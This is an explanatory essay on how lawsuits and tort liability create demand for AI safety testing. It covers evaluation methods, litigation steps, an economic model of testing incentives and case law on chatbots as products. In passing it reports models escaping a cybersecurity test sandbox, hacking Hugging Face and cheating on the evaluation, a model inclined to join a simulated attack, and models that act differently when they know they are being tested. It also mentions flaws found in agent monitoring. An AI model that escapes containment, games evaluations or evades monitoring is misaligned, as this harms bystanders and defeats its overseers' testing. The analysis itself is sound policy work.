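# Class actions, tort liability and the demand for AI safety evaluations

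## What are safety evaluations, and how can a lawsuit create demand for them?

People harmed by an AI system can sue the company that built it, and sometimes the company that sold or used it. Suits over injury rest mainly on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim money, called damages. Other suits rest on statutes against discrimination or deceiving consumers, and state governments bring some of these. Lawyers and economists have long held that the prospect of paying damages makes companies more careful. For a company that builds AI, being careful largely means testing what its systems do. Whether the threat of a suit actually leads to more or better tests is harder to establish than whether it should.

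A safety evaluation is a test, run by the developer or an outsider, of whether an AI system can or does cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines evaluations more broadly, as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. One method is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. In red teaming, people or automated programs act as attackers and search for inputs that make the system misbehave, adapting as they go. An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. An audit differs from these methods because it is a formal review of whether a company complies with a standard or policy, and it may not involve testing the model.

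### Three examples

A dangerous-capability test assesses what a model could do, or enable someone to do, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. To measure hacking skill, for instance, evaluators can place a model in an isolated network, give it a target to break into and record how far it gets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation when its models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A safety test can therefore cause damage itself, and this one has since led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

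Testing how a chatbot answers a user in distress takes no special equipment. Testers send messages that a person in crisis might write, then grade the replies on whether they point to help or supply a method of self-harm. Contractors for Meta sent messages of this kind to other companies' chatbots, according to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by WIRED. They posed as minors on fake accounts, asked about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm, and logged the answers in spreadsheets. One round in August 2025 included more than 45,000 prompts. The documents WIRED saw do not show what Meta did with the answers. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, tested Meta's assistant and found that it did not consistently provide help to teenagers in crisis.

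A bias test on a hiring tool can start by comparing how often it selects people from different groups. Suppose a program screens résumés and passes 50 of every 100 men to a recruiter, but only 30 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's. Under US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 80% was a sign of adverse impact, so a tester would flag this program and then check whether the résumés differed in ways that matter for the job. Getting the data is often harder than calculating the ratio, because the tester has to know the applicants' sex or race.

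### Who runs the tests, and who pays

Developers mostly fund and run their own safety evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they built and tested a model. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared across developers, and in some cases the developers helped fund them. These counts cover only what companies chose to disclose about their most advanced models, so they don't show how much testing is done by, say, a vendor of hiring software.

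Philanthropy and governments pay for much of the rest. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, had not accepted payment from the leading labs for evaluations when its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote about its fundraising. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund instead.

Outside evaluators need access as well as money. They have typically reached a model through the same kind of interface that customers use. The auditing institute AVERI, whose launch Fortune (2026) covered, places such limited testing at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent exceptions. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI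 agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days, though they could not query the model involved. Regulation has also begun to involve outsiders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using independent external evaluators. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year, but to audit compliance.

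### How a civil suit proceeds

An American civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states what happened, which law the defendant broke and what the court should do about it. In May 2022 rental applicants filed one against SafeRent, which sells landlords a score for screening tenants. According to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC (2022)), they alleged that the score relied on credit history, which is a poor predictor of a good tenancy and counts disproportionately against Black and Hispanic applicants and people with housing vouchers.

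The defendant usually replies with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at once because the complaint, even if every fact in it is true, gives the plaintiff no legal claim. SafeRent argued that it could not be liable for discrimination because landlords made the final decision. The plaintiffs, supported by the US Department of Justice, answered that the score still played a role in access to housing (Fortune, 2024). In July 2023 the judge let the federal and Massachusetts discrimination claims go ahead, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs.

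A case that survives reaches discovery, where each side can compel the other to provide relevant evidence, such as emails, internal reports, test results and testimony under oath. Plaintiffs who want to represent others with the same claim must also ask the judge to certify a class. In SafeRent's case, the judge certified a class only as part of a settlement. The class in the *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) included voucher holders who had been denied a home in Massachusetts since May 2021 because of their SafeRent score. When people sue separately over similar injuries, a court can put their cases before one judge, as California has done with many of the suits against OpenAI.

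The next stage is trial, but most suits settle before it, and some settle during it. For example, trial in the state attorneys general's federal case against Meta, over the harm that Instagram and Facebook allegedly do to children, opened on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, the states announced a proposed settlement of up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). A plaintiff who wins at trial may receive damages, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), or both.

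Tort law has two main grounds for a claim, and each requires the plaintiff to prove different things. Under negligence, a company owes damages if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the injury. The court compares what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done in its place, which can include testing.

Under strict liability, a company owes damages for the harm it caused even if it was careful. In product cases, the plaintiff still has to show that the product was defective, so manufacturers do not have to pay for every accident.

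### Four routes from a suit to a test

**Expected damages.** A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them whenever prevention costs less, and to do that it usually has to find the hazards first. The company doesn't have to be sued itself, since a settlement like Meta's is a warning to every company with a similar product. But this incentive may be limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create, and lists liability among the ways to shift more of it onto them.

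A developer that looked for a danger, recorded what it found and fixed the problem can use that record to defend itself before a jury. How much the record helps depends on the legal basis of the claim. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* describes due care as a "safe harbor" under negligence: a company that meets the standard does not pay, even if someone was hurt. Pure strict liability offers no such protection, so testing helps only so far as it prevents the injury or the defect. Companies already use similar defenses outside court. When WIRED exposed the contractors' fake accounts, Meta defended the work as responsible and standard in the industry. But a defense based on industry standards rewards a company for matching its rivals' tests and gives it little reason to go beyond them.

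Discovery in a lawsuit about something else can reveal that a company tested badly or never tested. New Mexico sued Meta over design choices that allegedly left children exposed to predators. In February 2026, Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness in the case, described Meta's internal red-teaming results to the court. Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a digest of the news coverage, gives the failure rates from a June 2025 report: 66.8% for child sexual exploitation, 63.6% for sexual, violent and hateful content, and 54.8% for suicide and self-harm. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* confirms that the figures came from Meta's own tests.

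It is less clear what the results prove. The digest connects them with Meta AI Studio, a tool for making personalized chatbots that had been public since July 2024, and McCoy testified that red teaming should happen before a public release. But the headline of the original story, Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), describes the product as unreleased. If the headline is right, the tests served their purpose by finding serious failures before release, and the company that ran them looks better than one with no results to hand over. A jury may disagree. Developers know this, and they also know that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, may let them withhold some documents from the other side.

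In a lawsuit, a missing safety test can be as awkward for a developer as a bad result. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging, among much else, that it rushed from one model release to the next with insufficient safety testing. If those cases reach discovery, the states can ask for records of any tests OpenAI ran, and their lawyers will point out what it didn't test.

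A court can order testing, or a defendant can agree to it in a settlement. SafeRent promised that if it develops another score to use after five years, an independent organization that the plaintiffs accept will validate it first. Meta's proposed settlement provides for an independent auditor with access to the company's nonprivileged data, systems and staff. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), the auditor would report to a committee of attorneys general and the public would get summaries. This is closer to an audit than to a safety evaluation, because the auditor would check whether Meta keeps its promises on matters such as time limits and notifications.

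In November 2026, California challenged how OpenAI tests its models in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them, with too little supervision, in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", and that the attack on Hugging Face was the foreseeable result. An injunction addressing these allegations would change how OpenAI tests, and could well mean fewer tests for a time.

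Many suits end without such an order, or without one that is public. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, settled with several families over harm to their children. ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available.

### More testing, better testing, and what follows from it

For large developers, the number of tests may be the wrong measure of a lawsuit's effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes evaluations of model capabilities as almost ubiquitous but says their rigor varies greatly. A lawsuit that led a large developer to run one more weak benchmark would increase the number of tests but provide little information.

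The quality of an evaluation is hard for a court to judge because small choices in its design change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether it answers multiple-choice or open-ended questions. A developer worried about lawsuits could pick the format that makes its model look safer and still say truthfully that it had tested. Even a developer acting in good faith can miss a safety problem. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", that showed a strong propensity to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations had not detected severe misalignment in it. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

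*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes developers for reporting their safety results in too little detail, which makes the results hard for others to use. Litigation can make the numbers public, as it did with Meta's about eight months after the company's report, but only once someone has sued, and only for one company at a time. A confidential settlement can also keep the numbers secret.

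A company can also change its product without testing it, or test it without changing anything. According to Fortune (2026), Character.AI had barred minors by the time it settled, one of several changes that the company says improve safety. The ban may matter more to those children than any evaluation, whatever part the lawsuits played in it. SafeRent stopped scoring voucher holders. It must have a score validated by an outside party only if it introduces a new one, so it could comply with the settlement indefinitely without commissioning a test.

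## When does the threat of damages make testing worth its cost?

A developer that cares only about money will run a safety test if the test costs less than the losses the developer can expect to avoid by running it. Economists calculate expected losses by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. The example below uses invented round numbers and assumes that the developer is risk neutral, which means that it treats a 20% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $20 million.

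### One test and one possible flaw

Suppose the developer is about to release a product that has a serious flaw with probability *q* = 20%. An unfixed flaw will do *H* = $100 million of harm to other people. A test costs *t* = $2 million and always finds the flaw if there is one. A fix costs *F* = $10 million and removes the danger completely. If harm occurs, the developer expects to pay a share *p* of it in damages.

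Releasing without a test costs nothing today, but the developer can expect to pay *qpH* later, which is $20 million times *p*. Testing costs $2 million for certain, plus a one-in-five chance of having to spend $10 million on the fix, which makes $4 million on average. So testing is the cheaper choice when

*t* + *qF* < *qpH*.

With these numbers, that means 4 < 20*p*, so *p* has to exceed 20%. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would compare $4 million with $20 million and run the test. One that expected to pay for a tenth of it would compare $4 million with $2 million and skip the test, even though testing would save $16 million on average, counting the victims' losses.

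A company needs less pressure to fix a flaw than to look for one. Once a developer has tested for a flaw and found it, the $2 million is already spent, so the fix is worth making whenever *F* is less than *pH*, which here means a *p* above 10%. A developer that expects to pay between 10% and 20% of the harm would fix a flaw that someone else found, but wouldn't pay to test for one itself. Free tests by outsiders, like those Common Sense Media ran on Meta's assistant, could make the most difference to companies in that range.

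The developer could also skip the test and apply the $10 million fix every time. A $2 million test is useful partly because, four times out of five, the developer learns that it doesn't need the fix. A worse test is worth running only if the threat of damages is stronger or the test is cheaper. If the test catches the flaw only half the time, *p* has to exceed 30% before the same $2 million is worth spending.

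### Why developers expect to pay for only part of the harm

Many injured people never sue. They may not realize that a product hurt them, or the loss may be too small to interest a lawyer. Even in American general aviation (roughly, civil flying outside the airlines), where accidents are hard to overlook, only about one in three led to litigation, according to a 1991 study by Andrew Craig cited in Helland and Tabarrok's *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008). The share of the harm that reached a court was probably larger, since people are more likely to sue over a death than over minor damage to a plane. But if the developer in the example faced suits over only a third of the harm, *p* could not be higher than 33%.

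Those who do sue have to prove that the product caused the injury. A family suing over a suicide, for example, has to show that what a chatbot wrote led to the death, and the company's lawyers will look for other explanations. If plaintiffs can prove causation for 60% of the harm they sue over, *p* drops from a third to a fifth, and the developer no longer gains by testing.

A company also can't pay more than it has. Shavell (2005) calls the inability to pay fully for harm done the judgment-proof problem in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory. The problem is worst for rare disasters. If the flaw in the example had only a 2% chance of existing but would do $1 billion of harm, the expected harm would still be $20 million. Testing and any fix would cost only $2.2 million on average, because the fix would seldom be necessary, so testing would be even more worthwhile for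 society than before. But a start-up with $50 million in assets could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be only $1 million and it would save money by not testing. Compulsory insurance is one proposed remedy.

Insurance can also weaken the threat of damages for companies that are able to pay them. An insured developer gains little from a test if testing doesn't change its premium. *Products Liability* (Geistfeld, 1997) reports that a study for the US Department of Commerce found insurers in the 1970s rarely based liability premiums on how risky a manufacturer's products were. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) points out that insurers can raise the premium after a claim, so some of the incentive survives. It also shows theoretically that a risk-averse company may turn down a free test. Before the test, the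 company can buy cover at a price that reflects the average danger. Afterwards, the price depends on the result, and the company may dislike that gamble more than it values the chance to choose its precautions better.

Legal costs, by contrast, strengthen the incentive to test. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites studies in which the two sides together spent more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims of product accidents received. The developer's share of those expenses affects its decision just as damages do. If a developer expects to pay damages for 14% of the harm and spends 50 cents on its defense for each dollar of damages, its total expected cost is 21% of the harm, which is just enough to justify the test.

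### When a record of knowledge raises the damages

So far we have assumed that a developer that tests can fix the problem completely, so it owes no damages. Suppose instead that the fix removes only four fifths of the harm and leaves $20 million. The victims sue over the remaining harm, and in discovery their lawyers obtain the test report, which shows that the developer knew about the danger before the release. Let *m* be the factor by which that evidence multiplies the damages.

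Punitive damages, which punish conduct such as conscious disregard of a known danger, are the obvious reason for *m* to exceed 1. The record could also make the case easier to prove. If it doubled the plaintiffs' chance of winning and raised the average award by half, *m* would be 3.

If *p* is 50%, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay damages of 20% × 50% × $100 million, or $10 million. A developer that tests spends the same $4 million as before on testing and fixing, and expects to pay damages on the remaining harm of 20% × 50% × $20 million × *m*, or $2 million × *m*. Testing therefore costs $6 million in total if the record makes no difference (*m* = 1) and $8 million if it doubles the damages (*m* = 2), both less than the $10 million expected without a test. The two choices cost the same at *m* = 3, and above that the developer does better not to test.

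For other values of *p*, testing pays as long as *m* is less than 5 − 1/*p*. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will test as long as *m* is below 4. One that expects to pay for 30% of it will stop testing once *m* passes about 1.7, and one that expects to pay for 25% will stop if there is any penalty on knowledge. The companies that expect to pay for the smallest share of the harm are therefore also the ones most easily deterred from testing by the risk of a damaging report.

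Jurors can also punish a deliberate failure to test. If they found it outrageous and doubled the damages, the developer would compare 4 + 2*m* with 20, and testing would be cheaper as long as *m* was below 8. The incentive to test therefore depends on how much more harshly a jury judges a company that knew of the danger than one that chose not to find out. Whether companies actually avoid research for this reason is a separate, empirical question.

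### Strict liability and negligence

All the calculations above assume strict liability. Under negligence, a careful developer pays no damages, so whether testing is worth its cost depends largely on whether a court would consider it careless to release a product without testing it.

If a court looks only at what the developer did about dangers it knew of, a developer that never tested pays nothing, because it knew of none, and one that tested has spent $4 million for no legal benefit. If the court regards the missing test as careless, the developer that didn't test faces $10 million in expected damages, while one that tested and fixed the flaw has taken due care and owes nothing for the remaining harm. The table gives the expected costs for *p* = 50%, a fix that removes four fifths of the harm, and no extra penalty for knowledge.

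| Rule | Test and fix | Release untested |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $6 million | $10 million |
| Negligence, where failing to test counts as careless | $4 million | $10 million |
| Negligence, where only ignoring a known flaw counts as careless | $4 million | $0 |

Developers usually can't be sure which kind of negligence rule a court will apply. With these numbers, a developer will test if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that a court would hold its failure to test against it.

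Shavell (1992) analyzed this problem formally in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary, he found that strict liability leads companies to acquire the socially optimal amount of information and then take the optimal amount of care. Under negligence, he found that the outcome depends on the version of the rule, including whether liability depends on the company's decision to become informed or only on the care it takes. Shavell assumes that companies are risk neutral and have no insurance, so his result for strict liability describes its effects when it works properly.

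Negligence can even produce too much testing. In an article from the same year, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that a company has too much incentive to become informed if meeting the standard of care frees it from liability. If *p* is 100% in the worked example, the developer pays for all the harm it is liable for. Testing replaces $20 million of expected harm with $2 million of expected fixing costs and $4 million of remaining harm, so a test is worth up to $14 million to society. Under strict liability, the developer faces the same figures and would pay up to $14 million. Under negligence, it also escapes liability for the remaining $4 million, so it would pay up to $18 million.

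That result requires a court that can tell good testing from bad. Shavell's survey shows that both rules lead to the right level of care if judges know that level and can see what the company did. If judges can't observe some part of a company's conduct, they can't include it in the standard, and a company under negligence has no legal reason to bother with it. His example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. Strict liability still gives the driver a reason to check, because the driver pays for the crash regardless of fault.

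Like the glance in the mirror, the quality of a safety evaluation is hard for a court to judge. Under strict liability, a test that costs $100,000 and never finds anything would bring the developer's expected cost to $10.1 million, slightly more than doing nothing. Under negligence, if the court accepts any test as due care, the same test would reduce the expected cost to $100,000, which no genuine test could match.

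Calling a rule strict doesn't settle which row of the table applies, because the plaintiff still has to prove a defect. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) points to a large legal literature holding that, for designs and warnings, "defect" means much the same as fault. A suit over a chatbot's design could therefore depend on what its developer should have done, even if the claim is called strict liability.

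### When the company has to publish what it finds

A rule that forces companies to disclose test results can backfire, even though it seems to complement liability. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show how in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, a company doesn't know how dangerous its product is unless it pays to find out, and buyers will pay less for a product they think is dangerous.

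Suppose 100 companies sell different products, each worth $100 to a buyer if it is safe. Half of the products are safe and the other half do $40 of harm to the average buyer, but no company knows which kind it has until it tests. Suppose also that disclosure is voluntary and 40 companies test. Twenty learn that their products are safe and announce it. The other 20 keep quiet, and buyers can't distinguish them from the 60 that never tested. The average harm from these 80 companies' products is $25, so they sell for $75, while products shown to be safe sell for $100. A test has an even chance of raising a company's price by $25 and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so it is worth $12.50 per sale before subtracting the cost of the test.

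If disclosure is mandatory, buyers can infer that a company that reports no result hasn't tested, and its product sells for $80. A test is equally likely to raise that price to $100 or lower it to $60, so the average gain is zero. In the full model, a test still has some value because the company can adjust its price and the quantity it sells to the result, but the value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer companies test. Either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure gives buyers any bad news that companies find, while companies discover more good news when disclosure is voluntary.

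The conclusion is the same under negligence. Companies take due care, so they are not liable for the harm that still happens, and buyers, who bear it, want to know how large it is. Under strict liability, by contrast, companies fully compensate injured buyers. Buyers will therefore pay $100 for a product whether or not it is dangerous, and a company that has to publish a bad result loses no sales. The duty to disclose then does not affect how much companies test. They still have some reason to test, because they will pay for the harm and want to set their prices accordingly.

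These results depend on some strong assumptions. In the model, the company chooses its level of care before it learns how dangerous the product is, so testing never leads to a fix, though finding problems to fix is the main reason to test an AI system. The government in the model can also tell whether a company has information it isn't sharing. The strict liability result requires full compensation. If buyers expected to recover only a third of their losses, the published test results would still matter to them, and the company would again have a reason not to test. The model also leaves out plaintiffs' lawyers, who could use mandatory disclosures as evidence at no cost.

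### Evidence from aircraft and medicine

Calculating how companies should respond to liability is much easier than observing how they do respond. Most of the studies below counted accidents, which are at best an indirect sign of how much anyone tested.

The best-known early study is by George Priest, who examined American accident statistics from the 1970s and 1980s. Product liability law expanded greatly in that period and lawsuits increased, but Priest found no discernible effect on accident rates. Polinsky and Shavell call the finding suggestive, but they also give the main objection to it, that the figures included many accidents unrelated to product defects. If defects caused 5% of accidents and liability prevented half of those, the total would fall by 2.5%, which is easy to miss when accident rates change for many other reasons.

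Craig and, separately, Robert Martin studied makers of small planes. These companies' spending on liability and legal defense grew about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s. The rate of fatal accidents showed no decline that could be linked to the increase. This is a better test than Priest's because a much larger change in liability affected one kind of product. But planes last for decades, and by 1994 about 70% of the fleet was more than 18 years old. A safer design introduced in 1985 would hardly have changed the accident figures for that decade, however much testing had gone into it.

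The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protects a manufacturer from most suits over an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once 18 years have passed since its delivery. According to AVweb's *GARA*, one exception is for a manufacturer that knowingly concealed information from the aviation regulator. This deals neatly with *m*, because the company loses its protection for hiding a danger, not for discovering it.

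Helland and Tabarrok used the cutoff as a natural experiment. They drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from registration and accident records for 1982 to 2003 and compared planes under and over 18 years old, before and after the law, allowing for differences between models and for the effects of age. The probability of an accident fell by about 11% once the owner could no longer sue the manufacturer. They got almost the same figure from planes that turned 18 in the years after the law passed. The effect disappeared when they reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, as expected if the law caused the drop. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a drop of about 15%, though it was not statistically significant.

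Accidents became rarer when liability ended, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. They flew much less at night and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The manufacturers had designed and built these planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. The study is therefore good evidence that people take more care when they can't expect compensation, but it provides no evidence about whether liability makes manufacturers test. How far even the first finding applies to AI depends on what the injured person could have done to prevent the harm. A rental applicant, for example, can't take similar precautions against an unfair score from a screening program.

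The law's effect on the industry may matter more here. Citing the US General Accounting Office, Helland and Tabarrok report that suits against typical manufacturers fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech, which had stopped making small planes because of liability, started again soon after the law passed. The worked example leaves out the option of not releasing the product. A company that takes this option causes no harm, but it also does no testing, and the public loses the product's benefits.

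Doctors provide the clearest sign that the fear of being sued leads to more testing. In work that Helland and Tabarrok cite, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that liability substantially increases defensive medicine, the tests and procedures that doctors order mainly to protect themselves. Such tests may do little for patients. The doctors' caution is also somewhat puzzling, because several studies cited by Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that malpractice payments typically stop at the limit of the doctor's insurance and that doctors rarely pay anything themselves. In the model's terms, their own *p* is close to zero. Perhaps they mind the lost time and the damage to their reputation more than the money, and the executives of an AI company might too.

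### The "uneasy case" and its critics

Polinsky and Shavell used the accident studies to support a broad attack on product liability. They accept that companies respond to incentives, but argue that a company which sells to the public already has two other reasons to make its products safe, so liability should be credited only with the safety it adds.

One of these is the fear of losing customers. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla lost 90% of its juice sales after an outbreak of *E. coli*. Audi's sales dropped by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration, which may not have had a mechanical cause. In the worked example, a developer that expects to lose profits equal to 25% of the harm will test even if nobody can sue it, and liability adds only the cost of the lawsuits.

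The other reason is regulation. New drugs have to go through clinical trials, and federal investigators look into every civil aircraft accident. Where both pressures are strong, as they usually are for widely sold products, Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to make little difference to safety. They say researchers found little difference for each of the several widely sold products studied. Given what the lawsuits cost, they conclude that product liability is often not worth having for such products. The argument is supposed to hold even if courts get every case right, so it doesn't rely on biased juries or excessive awards.

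Other economists have less faith in consumers. Geistfeld asks how a buyer would notice that one product carries a 2 in 10,000 risk of injury and another a risk of 1 in 10,000. Almost everyone who uses either product has no accident and so learns nothing about the difference. Buyers with good health insurance may not care much anyway, because their insurer will pay most of the bill and doesn't charge them more for owning dangerous products.

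Goldberg and Zipursky, two law professors, replied in the same journal. They called the evidence "surprisingly scant": some anecdotes about falling sales and a few inconclusive studies of whether strict liability deters better than negligence. They argued that those studies can't support the conclusion, because Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning would also eliminate negligence claims. Injured customers would then have fewer grounds for suing a manufacturer than under the English rule of 1842, which limited negligence claims to people who had bought directly from the seller. They added that hardly any body of law could produce the kind of statistical proof Polinsky and Shavell demand. They also objected that the article never mentions the principle that people should be able to hold a company to account for wrongfully injuring them.

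Polinsky and Shavell defended their position in a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude about Product Liability Is Justified*. Two years later, *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, a review from the libertarian Cato Institute, supported their view. It finds that product liability doesn't produce the efficient levels of safety that theory predicts. It also warns that courts find new technologies harder to judge than familiar ones, and that a bias against unfamiliar risks could discourage products that are safer overall.

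Goldberg and Zipursky are more convincing about the evidence. Priest's categories were too broad, and the aircraft fleet too old, for either study to detect a moderate effect, so their failure to find one doesn't show that liability is useless. The two studies do make a dramatic effect hard to believe. Polinsky and Shavell are more convincing about cost, and their critics concede that the system is expensive and in some ways unpredictable.

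By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, the case for liability is stronger for some AI products than for others. They think it is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because the victims aren't customers who can stop buying. SafeRent's customers are landlords, so a rejected tenant can't take business away from it. Hugging Face was likewise a bystander to OpenAI's cybersecurity test. The case is also stronger for products with small sales, which attract less attention from journalists and regulators. Many vendors of hiring software probably sell such products. A popular chatbot is closer to Tylenol, since newspapers will report a death and parents can cancel a subscription.

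Customers respond weakly, though, when a harm is small, rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to the product. People also seldom sue over such harms and struggle to prove them. A biased résumé filter can reject thousands of applicants without any of them finding out why. Its vendor faces little pressure from the market, and not much more from the courts if each applicant has to sue alone.

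## What does product liability law expect of a developer's testing?

In the United States, someone injured by a product can sue its maker under state law. The plaintiff has to show that the thing was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. A product can be defective because of its design, inadequate warnings, or a manufacturing fault in a single unit, though manufacturing faults matter less for software. Plaintiffs usually claim negligence as well, in case the strict liability claim fails. Test results, or the lack of them, can affect almost every step of the argument, although plaintiffs don't have to prove that the maker tested badly.

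### Is an AI system a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product, according to *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Many states follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Its examples of products are tangible things such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts generally don't treat ideas as products either. When a mother claimed that the video game Mortal Kombat had inspired a player to stab her son, a federal court in Connecticut held that the game wasn't a product for this purpose because the alleged harm came from its ideas.

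The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become attached to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its app was a service and that product liability doesn't extend to intangible content.

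Judge Anne Conway responded by separating Garcia's objections to the app's content from her objections to its design. Garcia objected to what the characters had said to her son, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also objected that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

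She relied partly on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court called the app a product because the claim did not concern any idea the app expressed. Courts have split over whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state let plaintiffs pursue product claims about particular functions of several platforms.

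Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a ride-hailing app. When a developer tests whether its model directs a suicidal user to help, it is testing what the model says, which sounds like content. But if the model fails to do this, plaintiffs can often describe the failure as a missing feature. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI for the estate of Tiru Chabba, who died in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), one of the complaint's main allegations is that ChatGPT has no proper way to pass dangerous conversations to a human. If courts accept such descriptions, developers have reason to test both the safeguards and the replies that get past them. If courts refuse, strict liability would encourage a developer to test its age check, but not what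 the chatbot says to people who pass it. Negligence law might still encourage developers to test those replies, since a negligence claim doesn't depend on the system being a product.

The *Garcia* ruling doesn't bind other courts. The judge decided only that the complaint, if true, was enough for the case to continue, and the case settled before anything was proved. Lawyers also disagree about how to read the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as explicitly rejecting a categorical argument against treating software as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after the ruling, and adds that courts have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for AI. The order's wording supports Chambers on the app's features, but it is still unclear how much of a chatbot's conversation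 counts as a feature.

Developers still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. Google, sued by a father over his son's suicide, argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the university shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Joshi's complaint against OpenAI quotes the company's own descriptions of ChatGPT as a product.

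A company that supplies only the underlying model may also have to defend a product liability claim. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to Character.AI's design and provided computing services that the app needed to run. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* that the judge let her proceed against Google as the maker of a component part. A model supplier therefore has some reason to test how its model behaves inside other companies' apps, at least if it helps to build them.

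### Two tests of a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer design that the maker could feasibly have used. The Restatement (Third) (1998) generally requires the plaintiff to show a reasonable alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in a 2015 asbestos case, *Aubin v. Union Carbide*, and kept the consumer expectations test. California uses both tests, but reserves the consumer expectations test for products that people understand well enough from everyday experience.

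A companion chatbot, for example, might stay in character when a user mentions suicide. Its developer could have added a safeguard that detects such messages, stops the role-play and shows a crisis line number.

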